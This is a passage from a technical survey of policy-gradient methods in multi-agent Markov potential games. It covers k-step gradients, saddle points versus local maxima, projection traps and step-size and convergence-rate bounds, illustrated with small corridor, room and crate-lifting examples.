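Hidden states can also create suboptimal local optima. In the running example of *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, a single learner moves between two rooms without knowing which one it is in. At each step, it receives a penalty of 1 for staying in the left room, 0 for staying in the right room, and 2 for changing rooms. With γ = 0.8 and a start in the left room, the total discounted penalty is 5 for always going left and 2 for always going right. Going right once and then reverting to left gives 6.8, because the learner changes rooms twice. With the paper's starting distribution (60% left, 40% right), "always left" is a local optimum, and gradient steps from nearby policies lead back to it.

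### Holding a plan for k steps

The two-room trap exists because the gradient measures the effect of changing only one action at a time. Suppose an agent that always goes left starts going right with a small probability ε, independently at each step. It goes right once with probability about ε, but twice in a row with probability ε², which contributes nothing to the derivative at ε = 0. The benefit of staying in the right room appears only after several consecutive moves to the right, so it does not affect the gradient.

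*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* proposes the *k-step policy gradient* as a remedy. It treats a random policy as a probability distribution over deterministic *plans*, each of which fixes an action for everything the agents might observe. The learner draws a plan, follows it for k steps, and draws again. Raising a plan's probability by ε now raises the chance of k consecutive steps under that plan by about ε, so the gradient includes the effect of all k steps. The Q-function now gives the return from following a particular plan for k steps and then going back to drawing plans at random.

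In the left room, following "always right" for one step before reverting to "always left" costs 6.8, two steps cost 5.84 and three cost 5.07, compared with 5 for staying with "always left". In the right room, following "always right" lowers the cost immediately. When the rooms are weighted by how often the learner draws a new plan in each, the savings exceed the losses once it holds a plan for at least three steps (k ≥ 3), so "always left" is no longer a local optimum.

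The theorem concerns lotteries that store one probability per plan. At any stationary point of the k-step objective that is a local optimum or has zero gradient, a plan drawn from the lottery has an expected return within

8γᵏ g_max / (1 − γ)

of the best deterministic plan, where g_max is the largest possible cost or reward in one step. The bound shrinks exponentially in k and contains no mismatch factor, so it also covers agents that start in only one state. Projected gradient steps approach this level at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of updates.

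The bound restricts nothing until γᵏ falls below 1/4, because two returns can never differ by more than 2g_max/(1 − γ). γᵏ first falls below 1/4 at k = 14 for γ = 0.9 and at k = 138 for γ = 0.99. In the paper's examples, a much smaller k is enough to escape the stationary point. The table lists the smallest k at which moving probability to the best plan increases the return. All returns are discounted totals, with costs counted as negative.

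| Example | Why the ordinary gradient gets stuck | Return when stuck | Best return | Smallest k that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, one agent | It can't tell the rooms apart | −5.4 | −1.2 | 3 |
| Number matching, two agents | Each sees only its own number | 24.2 | 95.8 | 3 |
| Pairs of buttons, two agents | They see each other in only one joint state | 41.7 | 152.2 | 7 |
| Row of seven cells, one agent | It never visits the far side | 7.3 | 140.7 | 6 |
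| Two paths on a grid, one agent | It never visits the better path | 34.4 | 142.5 | 4 |

A point can remain stationary under the new method and still satisfy the theorem. In the hidden-marker example, the two plans are "always ℓ" and "always r". By symmetry, drawing each with probability 1/2 remains stationary for every k. But the marker now crosses the middle only when the plan changes, so for k of 2 or more the average reward is 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.95 for k = 10. Once the agent stops drawing and keeps either plan, it earns 1 per step in the long run. The theorem's guarantee applies to a plan drawn from the lottery and then kept, and here both plans are optimal.

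The method requires a lot of computation for two reasons. First, longer stretches require longer simulations, repeated many times if the environment is random. In the limit of large k, the learner would have to compute the full value of every plan from every state, and could then simply pick the best. Second, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. The game with the buttons has only nine joint states but already has 576 joint plans. An agent with five actions and ten possible observations has 5¹⁰ plans, and two such agents have about 10¹⁴ joint plans. Some large amount of computation was to be expected. The paper notes that the general problem of controlling several agents with partial observations is NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time. The theorems also assume exact gradients.

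The guarantee doesn't extend to several agents that update separately. The theorem requires that the lottery can be any distribution over joint plans, as if one controller drew a plan for the whole team. The agents can carry out the final joint plan separately, because it is deterministic and splits into one plan per agent. During training, however, they must draw their plans together and keep a common record of the probabilities. Agents with a shared random seed and a common reward could perhaps do this without a central computer, but they would no longer be independent learners.

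The corridor game has only one state, so a plan is just a choice of corridor. If the robots draw their corridors separately and hold them for k steps, the expected reward in each step is J(p, q) for every k. The policy (0,0) therefore remains a local maximum for every k and falls short of the best joint policy by 1 per step, a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.9. If the robots drew their plans jointly, the bound for k = 100 would allow a shortfall of about 0.004. When they draw separately, the argument behind the theorem should still limit what one robot could gain by switching plans while the other's plan distribution stays fixed. Separate k-step learners could then recover the Nash guarantee that is lost with hidden states, but holding plans for longer would bring them no closer to (1,1).

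## Do learners end at local maxima or at saddle points?

Even when learners are guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium can be a local maximum or a saddle point. In the corridor game, two of the three equilibria are local maxima and the third is a saddle point. *Gradient play in stochastic games* classifies many equilibria of Markov potential games as local maxima or saddle points, assuming that agents see the full state, store action probabilities directly and visit every state.

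### Strict and fully mixed equilibria

An equilibrium is *strict* if every agent would do worse by changing its policy alone. Each agent then takes one fixed action in each state, because an agent that mixed two actions would be indifferent between them. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that, unless the potential is constant, the strict equilibria are exactly the potential's strict local maxima, the joint policies with higher potential than all others nearby.

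At a strict equilibrium, an agent that moves a small share x of its probability to other actions loses return in proportion to x. When two agents move together, their joint effect adds a term proportional to the product of their shares, which is much smaller than the losses, so the return still falls. This is why (0,0) is a local maximum in the corridor game. If an equilibrium isn't strict, some agent has a second policy with the same return. Both policies use only best actions, so every mixture of them gives that return too. Some of these mixtures are arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, so it can't be a strict local maximum.

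*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses the corridor objective without its constant term to show how far the robots would have to jump to escape. If both start at a probability p below 1/3 and raise it together by α, they gain only if 3(2p + α) > 2. Starting from 0.1, they would have to jump above 0.567. At that starting point, an observer who records both robots' choices needs about 275 episodes to tell with 95% confidence that the choices reinforce each other, but an independent learner records only its own choices.

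At a *fully mixed* equilibrium, every agent gives every action a positive probability in every state. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that these equilibria are saddle points. All of an agent's actions must be equally good, so no agent can change the potential alone. Take the smallest group of agents that has, in some state s, a joint action better than its current mix. If each member moves a share η of its probability in s to its part of that action, the potential rises by

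ηᵏ · d(s) · A / (1 − γ),

where k is the size of the group, A is the advantage of the joint action and d(s) is the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in s. The power k arises because the gain requires all k members to switch at once, and partial switches contribute nothing. The group's advantages average to zero under the current policy, so some other joint action has a negative A, and moving towards it lowers the potential. At (1/3, 1/3) in the corridor game, k is 2 and A is 2 − 2/3, so the reward per step rises by 4η²/3.

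With larger groups, the reward can rise very slowly. Suppose three agents earn 1 if an odd number of them choose a, and 0 otherwise. If agent i chooses a with probability pᵢ = 1/2 + uᵢ, the expected reward is 1/2 + 4u₁u₂u₃. At the fully mixed equilibrium, two agents can't change the expected reward even together, because the third still chooses a with probability 1/2, which makes an odd count as likely as an even one. All first and second derivatives of the expected reward are therefore zero there.

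The theorem doesn't cover the remaining equilibria, where no agent can gain by switching alone, some agent could switch without loss, and some actions have probability zero. These equilibria can be very good or very bad. If two agents each earn 1 whenever at least one of them chooses a, and the first always does, then any policy for the second gives a non-strict equilibrium with the best possible outcome. The next example shows a very bad equilibrium.

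### An equilibrium that is the worst joint policy

Let n agents earn 1 if all of them choose a, and 0 otherwise. If agent i chooses a with probability pᵢ, the joint objective is the product

J = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

When all agents choose b, the reward is 0, the lowest possible. With two or more agents, no agent can raise it alone, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Each agent's gradient is the product of the other agents' probabilities of choosing a, which is also 0. But if every agent chooses a with a small probability t, the expected reward is tⁿ, so the policy isn't a local maximum.

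For n = 2, the second derivatives are enough to show that the policy where all choose b is not a local maximum. The mixed derivative of p₁p₂ is 1, so J curves upward when both probabilities rise together. For n = 3, the mixed derivative with respect to p₁ and p₂ is p₃, which is 0 when all choose b. The other second derivatives are also 0 there, so a test based on slope and curvature can't distinguish this policy from a local maximum. In general, the first nonzero derivative at this point is of order n.

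Learners that start anywhere inside the policy set still leave, because all the slopes are positive there. The question is how long they need. Suppose all agents start at a small probability δ. By symmetry they stay equal, and each has slope pⁿ⁻¹. If time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, then for small steps

dp/dt = pⁿ⁻¹.

Integrating from δ to 1 gives the time to reach the best policy, which is ln(1/δ) for n = 2 and

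(δ^−(n−2) − 1) / (n − 2)

for larger n. For small δ this is about δ^−(n−2)/(n−2).

| Agents | Time from δ to 1 | Time for δ = 0.01 | Updates with step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/δ) | 4.6 | about 50 |
| 3 | 1/δ − 1 | 99 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | (1/δ² − 1)/2 | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| 5 | (1/δ³ − 1)/3 | about 333,000 | about 3.3 million |

The agents spend most of this time near their starting point. With four agents, three quarters of it passes before p doubles. Large teams can be slow even without an unlucky start. If 20 agents begin by choosing action a with probability 1/2, each agent's slope is about two millionths and the time is about 14,600.

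Softmax learners are even slower, because the action's own probability is a factor in both the slope for its score and the step from score to probability. The time they need grows like δ^−n/(2n). With three agents and δ = 0.01, they take about 170,000 time units to reach p = 1/2, while learners with direct parameterisation take 99 to finish.

### Why a random start avoids strict saddles

A saddle point is *strict* if the objective curves upward in at least one direction, meaning that the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, has a positive eigenvalue. The mixed equilibrium of the corridor game is strict, but the all-b policy with three agents is not, because its Hessian is zero.

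Near the corridor saddle, write p = 1/3 + u and q = 1/3 + v. The slopes are 3v and 3u, so one simultaneous update with step size η changes u to u + 3ηv and v to v + 3ηu. This multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + 3η and the difference u − v by 1 − 3η. The difference shrinks toward zero but the sum grows, so the robots reach the saddle only if the sum is exactly zero at the start, which means p + q = 2/3. These starts form a line through the square of possible policies, and the line separates the starts that lead to b from those that lead to a. A random start has probability zero of landing on this line. With a step size of 0.1, a sum that starts at 0.001 grows to 0.5 in 24 updates.

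Lee and Simchowitz (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, prove that gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost all starts in general. They work with minimisation, but reversing the sign of the objective turns the result into one about ascent. The argument has three steps:

1. If the objective is smooth and the step size is below 1/L, where L bounds the curvature, an update is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. No two starting points merge.
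2. Near a strict saddle, the update stretches at least one direction. By the stable manifold theorem, a standard result on dynamical systems, the nearby points that stay close and converge to the saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. This surface has zero volume.
3. Any other start that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after some finite number of updates. Because the update is smoothly invertible, the starts that land there after one update also have zero volume, and so do those that need two, three or any other number. Together, these sets still have zero volume.

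In the corridor game, L is 3. A step size of exactly 1/3 multiplies the difference u − v by zero, so a single update moves every joint policy onto the diagonal p = q or to the edge. The third step of the proof then fails because a set of starting policies with positive area lands on a line.

Lee and Simchowitz also cover block coordinate descent, in which agents would take turns updating, and mirror descent, which can update probabilities multiplicatively. *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points* (2019) extends the result to step sizes that shrink to zero, provided they shrink no faster than 1/k, where k is the number of updates.

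*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) proves that simultaneous gradient learners still avoid strict saddles from almost every starting point when they have different rewards and step sizes. The result requires each agent's step size to be below 1/L and the agents to choose from an open convex set that the updates never leave. The harder part of the proof is showing that the combined update is invertible, because with different rewards it no longer follows the gradient of one function.

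Avoiding strict saddles can mean avoiding Nash equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of potential games in which two agents each choose a real number, including one with the common reward −x²/2 − 2xy − y²/2. At (0,0), either agent loses by moving alone, but if they move equally far in opposite directions, the reward rises by the square of the distance. So (0,0) is both a strict Nash equilibrium and a saddle. This can't happen when agents choose probabilities over finitely many actions, because a small unilateral change from a strict equilibrium then lowers the reward in proportion to its size, which outweighs any joint gain. In this game, the loss and the joint gain both grow with the square of the change. Avoiding saddles is welcome in potential games because, if learning converges, it generically ends at a local maximum of the potential.

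These theorems don't cover saddles without upward curvature, such as the fully mixed equilibrium of the odd-number game. For games with one state, a volume argument shows that a set of starts with positive volume can't contract to a single interior point under the gradient flow (the limit of very small steps), however flat the objective is there. Expected reward is linear in each agent's own policy, so its second derivative with respect to any single pᵢ is zero. The sum of these derivatives is the rate at which the flow expands or contracts volume, so the flow preserves volume while every probability stays strictly between 0 and 1.

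### Approximate second-order stationary points

The avoidance theorems describe the limit of infinitely many updates. For a finite number of updates, the literature on policy optimisation uses a target between a stationary point and a local maximum. A policy with parameters θ is an *approximate second-order stationary point* if

‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε and λmax(∇²J(θ)) ≤ √(ρε),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change. The two tolerances match each other. A curvature of √(ρε), sustained over the distance √(ε/ρ), changes the slope by ε. If every saddle is strict, the exact version of the condition (ε = 0) holds only at local maxima.

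Policies can meet the target and still earn far less than the best reward. In the product game with three agents, if all agents choose a with probability 0.01, the gradient has length 0.00017 and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 0.02. These policies satisfy the definition for ε = 0.00035, but the team earns one millionth of the best reward.

*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2019) shows how a single policy-gradient learner can reach an almost locally optimal policy. The learner simulates episodes of random length, which makes its gradient estimates correct on average. It usually takes small steps, but at regular intervals it takes a larger one. The larger step amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate, which pushes the policy off a saddle point, and the small steps that follow carry it further uphill.

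This works only if the noise has a component in the uphill direction. The theorem therefore requires that rewards are all positive or all negative and stay away from zero, which a designer can achieve by adding a constant to every reward without changing the best policy. It also requires that every change of parameters noticeably alters the action probabilities (formally, that the *Fisher information matrix* is uniformly positive definite). Under these conditions the learner needs on the order of ε⁻⁹ steps, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies the number of steps by about 500.

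Later work reduced this cost:

- Yang, Zheng and Pan (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, obtained ε^−4.5 for plain policy gradient. They assume that any point with a small gradient and little upward curvature lies close to a local maximum around which the objective is strongly concave. The product game with three or more agents violates this assumption.
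- Mu and Klabjan (2023), in *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms*, allowed for the bias that arises when learners cut episodes short, and obtained ε^−6.5. They also gave the first such result for an actor-critic method, in which a second component, the critic, estimates the values.
- Methods that estimate curvature as well as slope had reached ε^−3.5 by 2022, according to *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points for Policy Optimization* (2023).
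- Sun, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization*, lowered the exponent to 3, which matches the theoretical lower bound under standard assumptions. At this rate, halving ε costs eight times as many samples. Their method uses curvature to correct old gradient estimates after each policy change, so that it needs fewer new samples.

These theorems are about one learner, but they allow many kinds of policy, including a product policy with separate parameters for each agent. Agents with a common reward together compute the same gradient estimate as a single learner. The 2019 theorem therefore also covers simultaneous independent learners if their parameters are unconstrained, they use the same episodes, and they enlarge their steps at the same updates.

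The conditions are harder to meet near deterministic policies, where teams get stuck. For a softmax agent with one score and two actions, the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls to zero as the agent approaches a fixed action. The requirement that it stay above a positive constant therefore holds only while the scores stay bounded. Approximate second-order stationarity is also a weak guarantee near these policies. The softmax robots at p = 0.999 and q = 0.001 almost always miss each other, yet they count as approximately second-order stationary for ε = 0.0023, because the gradient has length 0.0022 and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 0.002.

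### What probability limits change

The proof of saddle avoidance fails when agents store probabilities directly. Those probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and projecting them back into that range moves many different policies to the same boundary point. The update therefore has no inverse, which the proof requires.

*Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn, 2018) gives an example in which projected gradient descent converges to a strict saddle. The learner minimises a smooth function of x and y subject to x + y ≤ 0. The origin is a strict saddle because moving along (−1, −1) lowers the function. Yet the learner converges to the origin from every start in a small box next to (0.5, −0.5), for any constant step size below 2/3. Once the learner is on the line x + y = 0, each step points partly across the line and partly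 towards the origin. The projection removes the part across the line, so the learner moves along the line to the origin.

That constraint links x and y, whereas each independent agent has limits of its own. But a trap of this kind also exists with separate limits, as a small game with a common reward shows. Robots 1 and 2 can lift a crate only together, and robot 3 either blocks the aisle or stands clear. If it stands clear, the team earns 1 if both others lift and 0 otherwise. If it blocks the aisle, the team earns −1, minus another 1 for each robot that tries to lift. With lifting probabilities p₁ and p₂ and blocking probability q,

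J = (1 − q)p₁p₂ − q(1 + p₁ + p₂).

Robot 1's slope is (1 − q)p₂ − q, robot 2's is (1 − q)p₁ − q, and robot 3's is −(1 + p₁)(1 + p₂). Suppose the robots start at p₁ = p₂ = 0.2 and q = 0.8 with a step size of 0.1. While the aisle is often blocked, lifting lowers the team's expected reward, so both lifting probabilities fall to 0 after four updates. After eight updates, q is 0 too. The aisle is now clear, but robots 1 and 2 still don't lift because neither can gain by lifting alone, and the team stays at a reward of 0 instead of 1. If both lifted with a small probability t, the team would earn t².

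All starts close enough to this one end at the same corner, so the set of starts that end there has positive volume. Projected independent learners can therefore reach a Nash equilibrium that is not a local maximum with positive probability, even with exact gradients, a common reward and a single state. The trap is harder to escape if every action keeps a minimum probability m, as in sampling algorithms. At the corner of the reduced policy set, the slope for lifting is then (1 − m)m − m = −m², so the robots return to the corner after small deviations. Without such a minimum, a single random nudge to all three probabilities would free the robots, because blocking would return to 0 almost at once and the two lifting probabilities would then reinforce each other. Nouiehed and colleagues conjecture that random perturbations don't help in their example.

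One way to escape a saddle point is to check for a joint improvement whenever the gradient becomes small. *Escaping Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (2018) alternates ordinary projected steps with a search for a feasible direction of favourable curvature. For the robots, this direction depends on the mixed derivative with respect to p₁ and p₂, which measures how their choices interact. Neither robot can estimate that derivative from its own actions alone. The search can be computationally hard even for a central computer. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that checking second-order stationarity under linear constraints is NP-hard in general.

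Another remedy is an update rule that keeps positive probabilities positive, so it needs no projection. Panageas, Piliouras and Wang (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update as a Distributed Constrained Optimization Algorithm*, analyse learners that multiply each action's probability by 1 + ηᵢgᵢ(a) and then normalise, where gᵢ(a) is the slope for action a and ηᵢ is agent i's step size. For small enough steps, this rule is smoothly invertible. They prove that these learners converge to a point that fails a second-order test only from a set of starting points with zero volume. The objective can be any twice continuously differentiable function of the agents' probabilities, including the potential of a Markov potential game with finitely many states. The theorem does cover independent learners that update simultaneously under probability constraints.

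The test is weaker than the one for a local maximum because it considers only changes among actions that still have positive probability. Every deterministic Nash equilibrium therefore passes it, including the all-b policy in the product game and the corner where nobody lifts the crate. A corollary guarantees convergence to a point that passes the test, but it requires isolated stationary points. In the product game with three agents, any policy in which two agents always choose b is stationary whatever the third does, so these points form lines and are not isolated. The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Panageas and colleagues consider fast convergence unlikely, because it would solve congestion games that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

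The natural policy gradient is a closely related rule. Under softmax, it multiplies each probability by the exponential of the action's advantage scaled by the step size. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that independent agents using this rule converge to Nash equilibria if the step size is small enough. This result doesn't establish whether the equilibrium is a local maximum either.

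Multiplicative learners can still do better than their theorem guarantees. In the crate game, with the same start and small steps, both lifting probabilities fall to about 0.08 while the aisle is blocked. Because they never reach 0, each robot gains by lifting more often once robot 3 has nearly stopped blocking, and the team climbs to the best joint policy.

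## How fast do they converge, and with what step sizes?

Most of the guarantees so far assume small enough steps. In a Markov potential game, the largest safe step depends on L, a bound on the curvature of the potential Φ. When the joint policy moves by some distance, the gradient of Φ changes by at most L times that distance. Leonardos and colleagues use this bound to prove that Φ rises at every update if all agents use the same step size. The argument also works when each agent i has its own step size ηᵢ.

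### Why small steps raise the potential

Let gᵢ be agent i's gradient, which is also its block of the gradient of Φ, and let Δᵢ be the change in its policy in one update.

1. Because Φ has bounded curvature, a joint change raises it by at least the first-order estimate minus a quadratic correction:

   Φ(new) − Φ(old) ≥ Σᵢ gᵢ · Δᵢ − (L/2) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖².
2. Agent i's new policy is the valid policy nearest to πᵢ + ηᵢgᵢ. The valid policies form a convex set, so moving from the new policy back towards the old one can't bring the agent closer to that target. Written out, this means gᵢ · Δᵢ ≥ ‖Δᵢ‖²/ηᵢ.
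3. Substituting this for each agent gives

   Φ(new) − Φ(old) ≥ Σᵢ (1/ηᵢ − L/2) ‖Δᵢ‖².

Every agent that moves therefore adds a positive amount if its own step size is below 2/L. The step sizes may differ, and no agent has to know another's. In competitive games, by contrast, some convergence proofs rely on one agent learning much more slowly than the other. The agents need an estimate of L, and L grows with the number of agents.

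In a weighted potential game, agent i's gradient is its block of the gradient of Φ divided by its weight wᵢ, so the step-size condition becomes ηᵢ/wᵢ < 2/L. For ordinal potential games, Leonardos and colleagues have no bound on the curvature of Φ. They prove convergence only in the limit, without a rate, and only if Φ is differentiable.

### What happens when the steps are too large

Suppose two robots play a one-shot game in which each chooses corridor a or b, and they earn 1 if they choose the same corridor and 0 otherwise. If they choose a with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is 1 − p − q + 2pq, and the first robot's slope, the derivative with respect to p, is 2q − 1. Each robot stores only its own probability of choosing a. At each update, it adds the step size η times its slope and clips the result to [0, 1]. The robots start at (0.9, 0.2), where the expected reward is 0.26.

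With η = 2, the first robot moves to 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, which it resets to 0, and the second moves to 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8, which it resets to 1. They then alternate forever between (0, 1) and (1, 0), like the earlier robots that always jumped to their best reply. Starting points close to either mismatch lead to the same cycle.

With step size η = 0.25, the robots move to (0.75, 0.4), then to (0.70, 0.525), and reach (1, 1) at the sixth update. The expected reward rises at every update.

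The curvature bound here is L = 2, so the proof allows steps below 1. That threshold is exact for equal step sizes, because at η = 1 a pair that starts at (1, 0) swaps corridors forever. If the step sizes differ, the condition can be weaker. The expected reward is linear in each robot's own probability, so only the product of the two changes can lower the reward, and the same algebra shows that the reward never falls as long as η₁η₂ ≤ 1. For example, one robot could use a step size of 5 if the other used 0.1. In this game the robots could also use steps of any size if they took turns updating.

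*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* cites a result that multiplicative updates behave chaotically in some potential games when the step size is large.

### The bound for projected gradient ascent

For agents that see the full state and store their action probabilities directly, *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves convergence with the step size

η = (1 − γ)³ / (2Σ|Aᵢ|),

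where |Aᵢ| is the number of agent i's actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The cube reflects how long the effects of a policy change last. A change alters which states the agents visit over roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the rewards it affects can add up to 1/(1 − γ) as well.

With this step size, the Nash gap tends to zero. The theorem also bounds the time needed. The average of the squared Nash gap over T updates is at most ε² once

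T ≥ 64 M² (Φ_max − Φ_min) |S| Σ|Aᵢ| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

where |S| is the number of states and M is the mismatch factor from the gradient-domination inequality, taken over all pairs of joint policies.

The 1/ε² dependence follows from the ascent inequality. Gradient domination bounds an agent's Nash gap by M times its first-order gain, and the projection step bounds that gain by roughly √(2|S|)/η times the distance the agent moves. An update at which the gap is at least ε must therefore move the policy by at least a constant times ε, which raises the potential by at least a constant times ε². The potential can't rise by more than Φ_max − Φ_min in total, so the number of such updates is at most proportional to 1/ε². If the agents use different step sizes, the smallest one determines the bound, so an agent whose step size is ten times smaller than the others' makes the bound about ten times larger.

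Take two agents with two actions each, one state, a shared reward between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The step size is 0.001/8 = 0.000125. With one state M is 1, and the potential ranges over at most 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so

T ≥ 64 × 10 × 4 / (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁸.

With γ = 0.99, the same formula gives about 2.6 × 10¹².

The corridor game shows how loose this bound is. If we halve its rewards so that they lie between 0 and 1 and start both robots at p = q = 1/2, each update with the theorem's step size multiplies the distance of p from 1/3 by about 1.0009. The Nash gap falls to 0.1 after about 1,460 updates.

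Part of the difference comes from the criterion, which averages the squared gap over all updates. The gap rises from 1.25 to 1.67 before it falls, and the average includes those early values. The average squared gap drops to 0.01 only after about 290,000 updates, long after the robots have settled on corridor a. The bound is still almost 900 times larger than this number, mainly because it must cover games in which a policy change alters later states, and this cannot happen with a single state. The curvature of this potential is 7.5, whereas the theorem's step size corresponds to a curvature of 8,000. If the robots knew the true curvature and used η = 1/7.5, they would reach (2/3, 2/3) after one update and (1, 1) after two.

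Leonardos and colleagues have a similar result, but it guarantees only that at least one of the first T joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, with T again proportional to 1/ε². Their step size is (1 − γ)³/(2nγA_max), where A_max is the largest number of actions any agent has. Because of the γ in the denominator, the step size grows without limit as γ approaches 0. That can't be right, since the cycling game has γ = 0, but the extra γ makes little difference at γ = 0.9.

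When a guarantee covers only the average or the best policy, an independent learner can't tell which policy was good, because it can't measure the Nash gap. *Gradient play in stochastic games* suggests choosing an update at random. With probability at least 2/3, the squared gap at that update is at most 3ε².

The independent learners' bound grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, but it is only for reaching an approximate equilibrium. The corresponding bound for a central controller grows with the product of those counts and is for reaching a nearly optimal joint policy.

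Convergence is much faster close to a strict equilibrium, where the slopes don't shrink as the agents approach. Each update therefore covers a fixed distance, and the agents reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many updates. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves this for all Markov games, with or without a potential, and for any step size. The neighbourhood where this is guaranteed is tiny, though. For corridor b in the halved game, it contains only policies that choose a with probability below about 0.00004, although small steps lead to the equilibrium from everywhere with p and q below 1/3.

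### Faster update rules

The gradient for a state is proportional to how often the agents visit it, so agents learn slowly in rare states. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drops this visit frequency from the update. Each agent adds η times its averaged Q-function to its action probabilities and projects the result back onto the set of valid probability distributions, a method called *projected Q-ascent*. The convergence bound then has no explicit dependence on the number of states, only on a mismatch factor that never exceeds that number.

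For agents with a shared reward, the convergence proof uses a step size of (1 − γ)/(2nA_max), which is 0.0125 for the two robots. The update omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so this step is equivalent to an ordinary gradient step of 0.00125, ten times the step in *Gradient play in stochastic games*. For other potential games, Ding and colleagues can prove the 1/ε² rate only with a step size proportional to (1 − γ)⁴ and inversely proportional to the cube of the mismatch factor.

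In the natural policy gradient, each independent agent rescales its own gradient by the inverse of its own Fisher information matrix. Under a product policy, the terms of the joint matrix that link two agents average to zero, leaving one block per agent. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* uses this to show that the agents' separate updates together are one natural-gradient step on Φ. Its theorem guarantees that the last policy converges but gives no rate, and it requires a step size below (1 − γ)³/(27n²A_max²M), which is 0.0000023 for the two robots.

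Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, allow a much larger step and improve the rate from 1/ε² to 1/ε. Their analysis uses two quantities. The first, c, is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its currently best actions during learning. The *suboptimality gap* δ is the smallest difference in value between an agent's best and second-best action. If neither is close to zero, each multiplicative update obtains at least a fixed fraction of the first-order gain still available. The potential then rises in proportion to the Nash gap instead of its square, and the average gap over K updates is at most

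2Mφ_max / (K(1 − γ)) × (1 + 2√n φ_max / (cδ(1 − γ))),

where φ_max is the largest one-step potential, here 1. For the halved corridor game from p = q = 1/2, c is 0.5 and δ is 0.25, so an average gap of 0.1 takes at most about 45,000 updates. That compares with 260 million above, although the older theorem averages the squared gap.

The constants depend on the path of learning, so the guaranteed rate can disappear. If the robots start near the saddle at (1/3, 1/3), both corridors are almost equally good and δ is close to zero. The bound grows without limit as δ approaches zero. If an agent is indifferent between two best actions at the final equilibrium, the limiting gap also can't be used unless the analysis treats those actions as one best set. Sun and colleagues treat ties this way, but δ can still vanish as two actions approach a tie. They assume that δ has a positive limit and that stationary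 points are isolated. In a test with three agents, random shared rewards and 3, 4 and 5 actions, δ settled at a positive value and c rose towards 1.

A small c means that softmax learners have nearly stopped choosing their best action, as in the mismatch described earlier. One remedy is a *log-barrier*, a bonus of λ times the logarithms of the action probabilities, which keeps every probability away from zero. According to Sun and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Runyu Zhang, Jincheng Mei and others proves a rate of 1/ε² for this method that does not depend on c. The bonus also shifts the point the agents converge to, so λ must shrink with ε. In the three-agent test, the learners with a barrier improved quickly at first but never reached an exact equilibrium.

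The table uses the halved corridor game with γ = 0.9 and starts at p = q = 1/2. The fourth column gives the number of updates until the robots' current policies reach a Nash gap of 0.1. N is Σ|Aᵢ|, which is 4 here.

| Method | Proved step size | Step for the two robots | Updates to a gap of 0.1 | Bound on updates | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient, *Gradient play in stochastic games* | (1 − γ)³/(2N) | 0.000125 | about 1,460 | order 1/ε² | average squared gap; last policy only in the limit |
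| Projected gradient, Leonardos and colleagues | (1 − γ)³/(2nγA_max) | 0.00014 | about 1,320 | order 1/ε² | best policy |
| Projected Q-ascent with a shared reward, Ding and colleagues | (1 − γ)/(2nA_max) | 0.0125 | about 150 | order 1/ε² | average gap, hence also the best policy |
| Natural gradient, *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* | below (1 − γ)³/(27n²A_max²M) | 0.0000023 | about 290,000 | no rate | last policy, in the limit |
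| Natural gradient, Sun and colleagues | (1 − γ)²/(2√n φ_max) | 0.0035 | about 190 | order 1/ε if c and δ stay positive | average gap |
| Softmax with log-barrier, 2022 | 0.1 in the three-agent test | – | – | order 1/ε² | average squared gap |

The two rows for the natural gradient describe the same update rule. The roughly 1,500-fold difference between them comes entirely from the proofs.

### What it costs to estimate the gradient

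All these rates assume exact gradients. Agents that learn from experience must estimate their gradients, and the estimates get noisier as an agent settles on an action. In the corridor game with its original rewards, the first robot's REINFORCE estimate is its reward divided by p whenever it chooses a. At p = q = 1/2, the robot needs about 475 episodes to estimate its slope with a standard error of 0.1. At p = 0.01 and q = 1/2, the slope is the same, but the robot needs about 20,000 episodes because it rarely chooses a and multiplies the reward by 100 when it does.

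Giving every action a minimum probability limits the noise in the gradient estimates, but it moves the policy slightly away from an equilibrium. Noise also requires smaller steps, because an update with step size η raises the potential by an amount proportional to η, while noise can lower it by up to an amount proportional to η² times the variance of the estimate.
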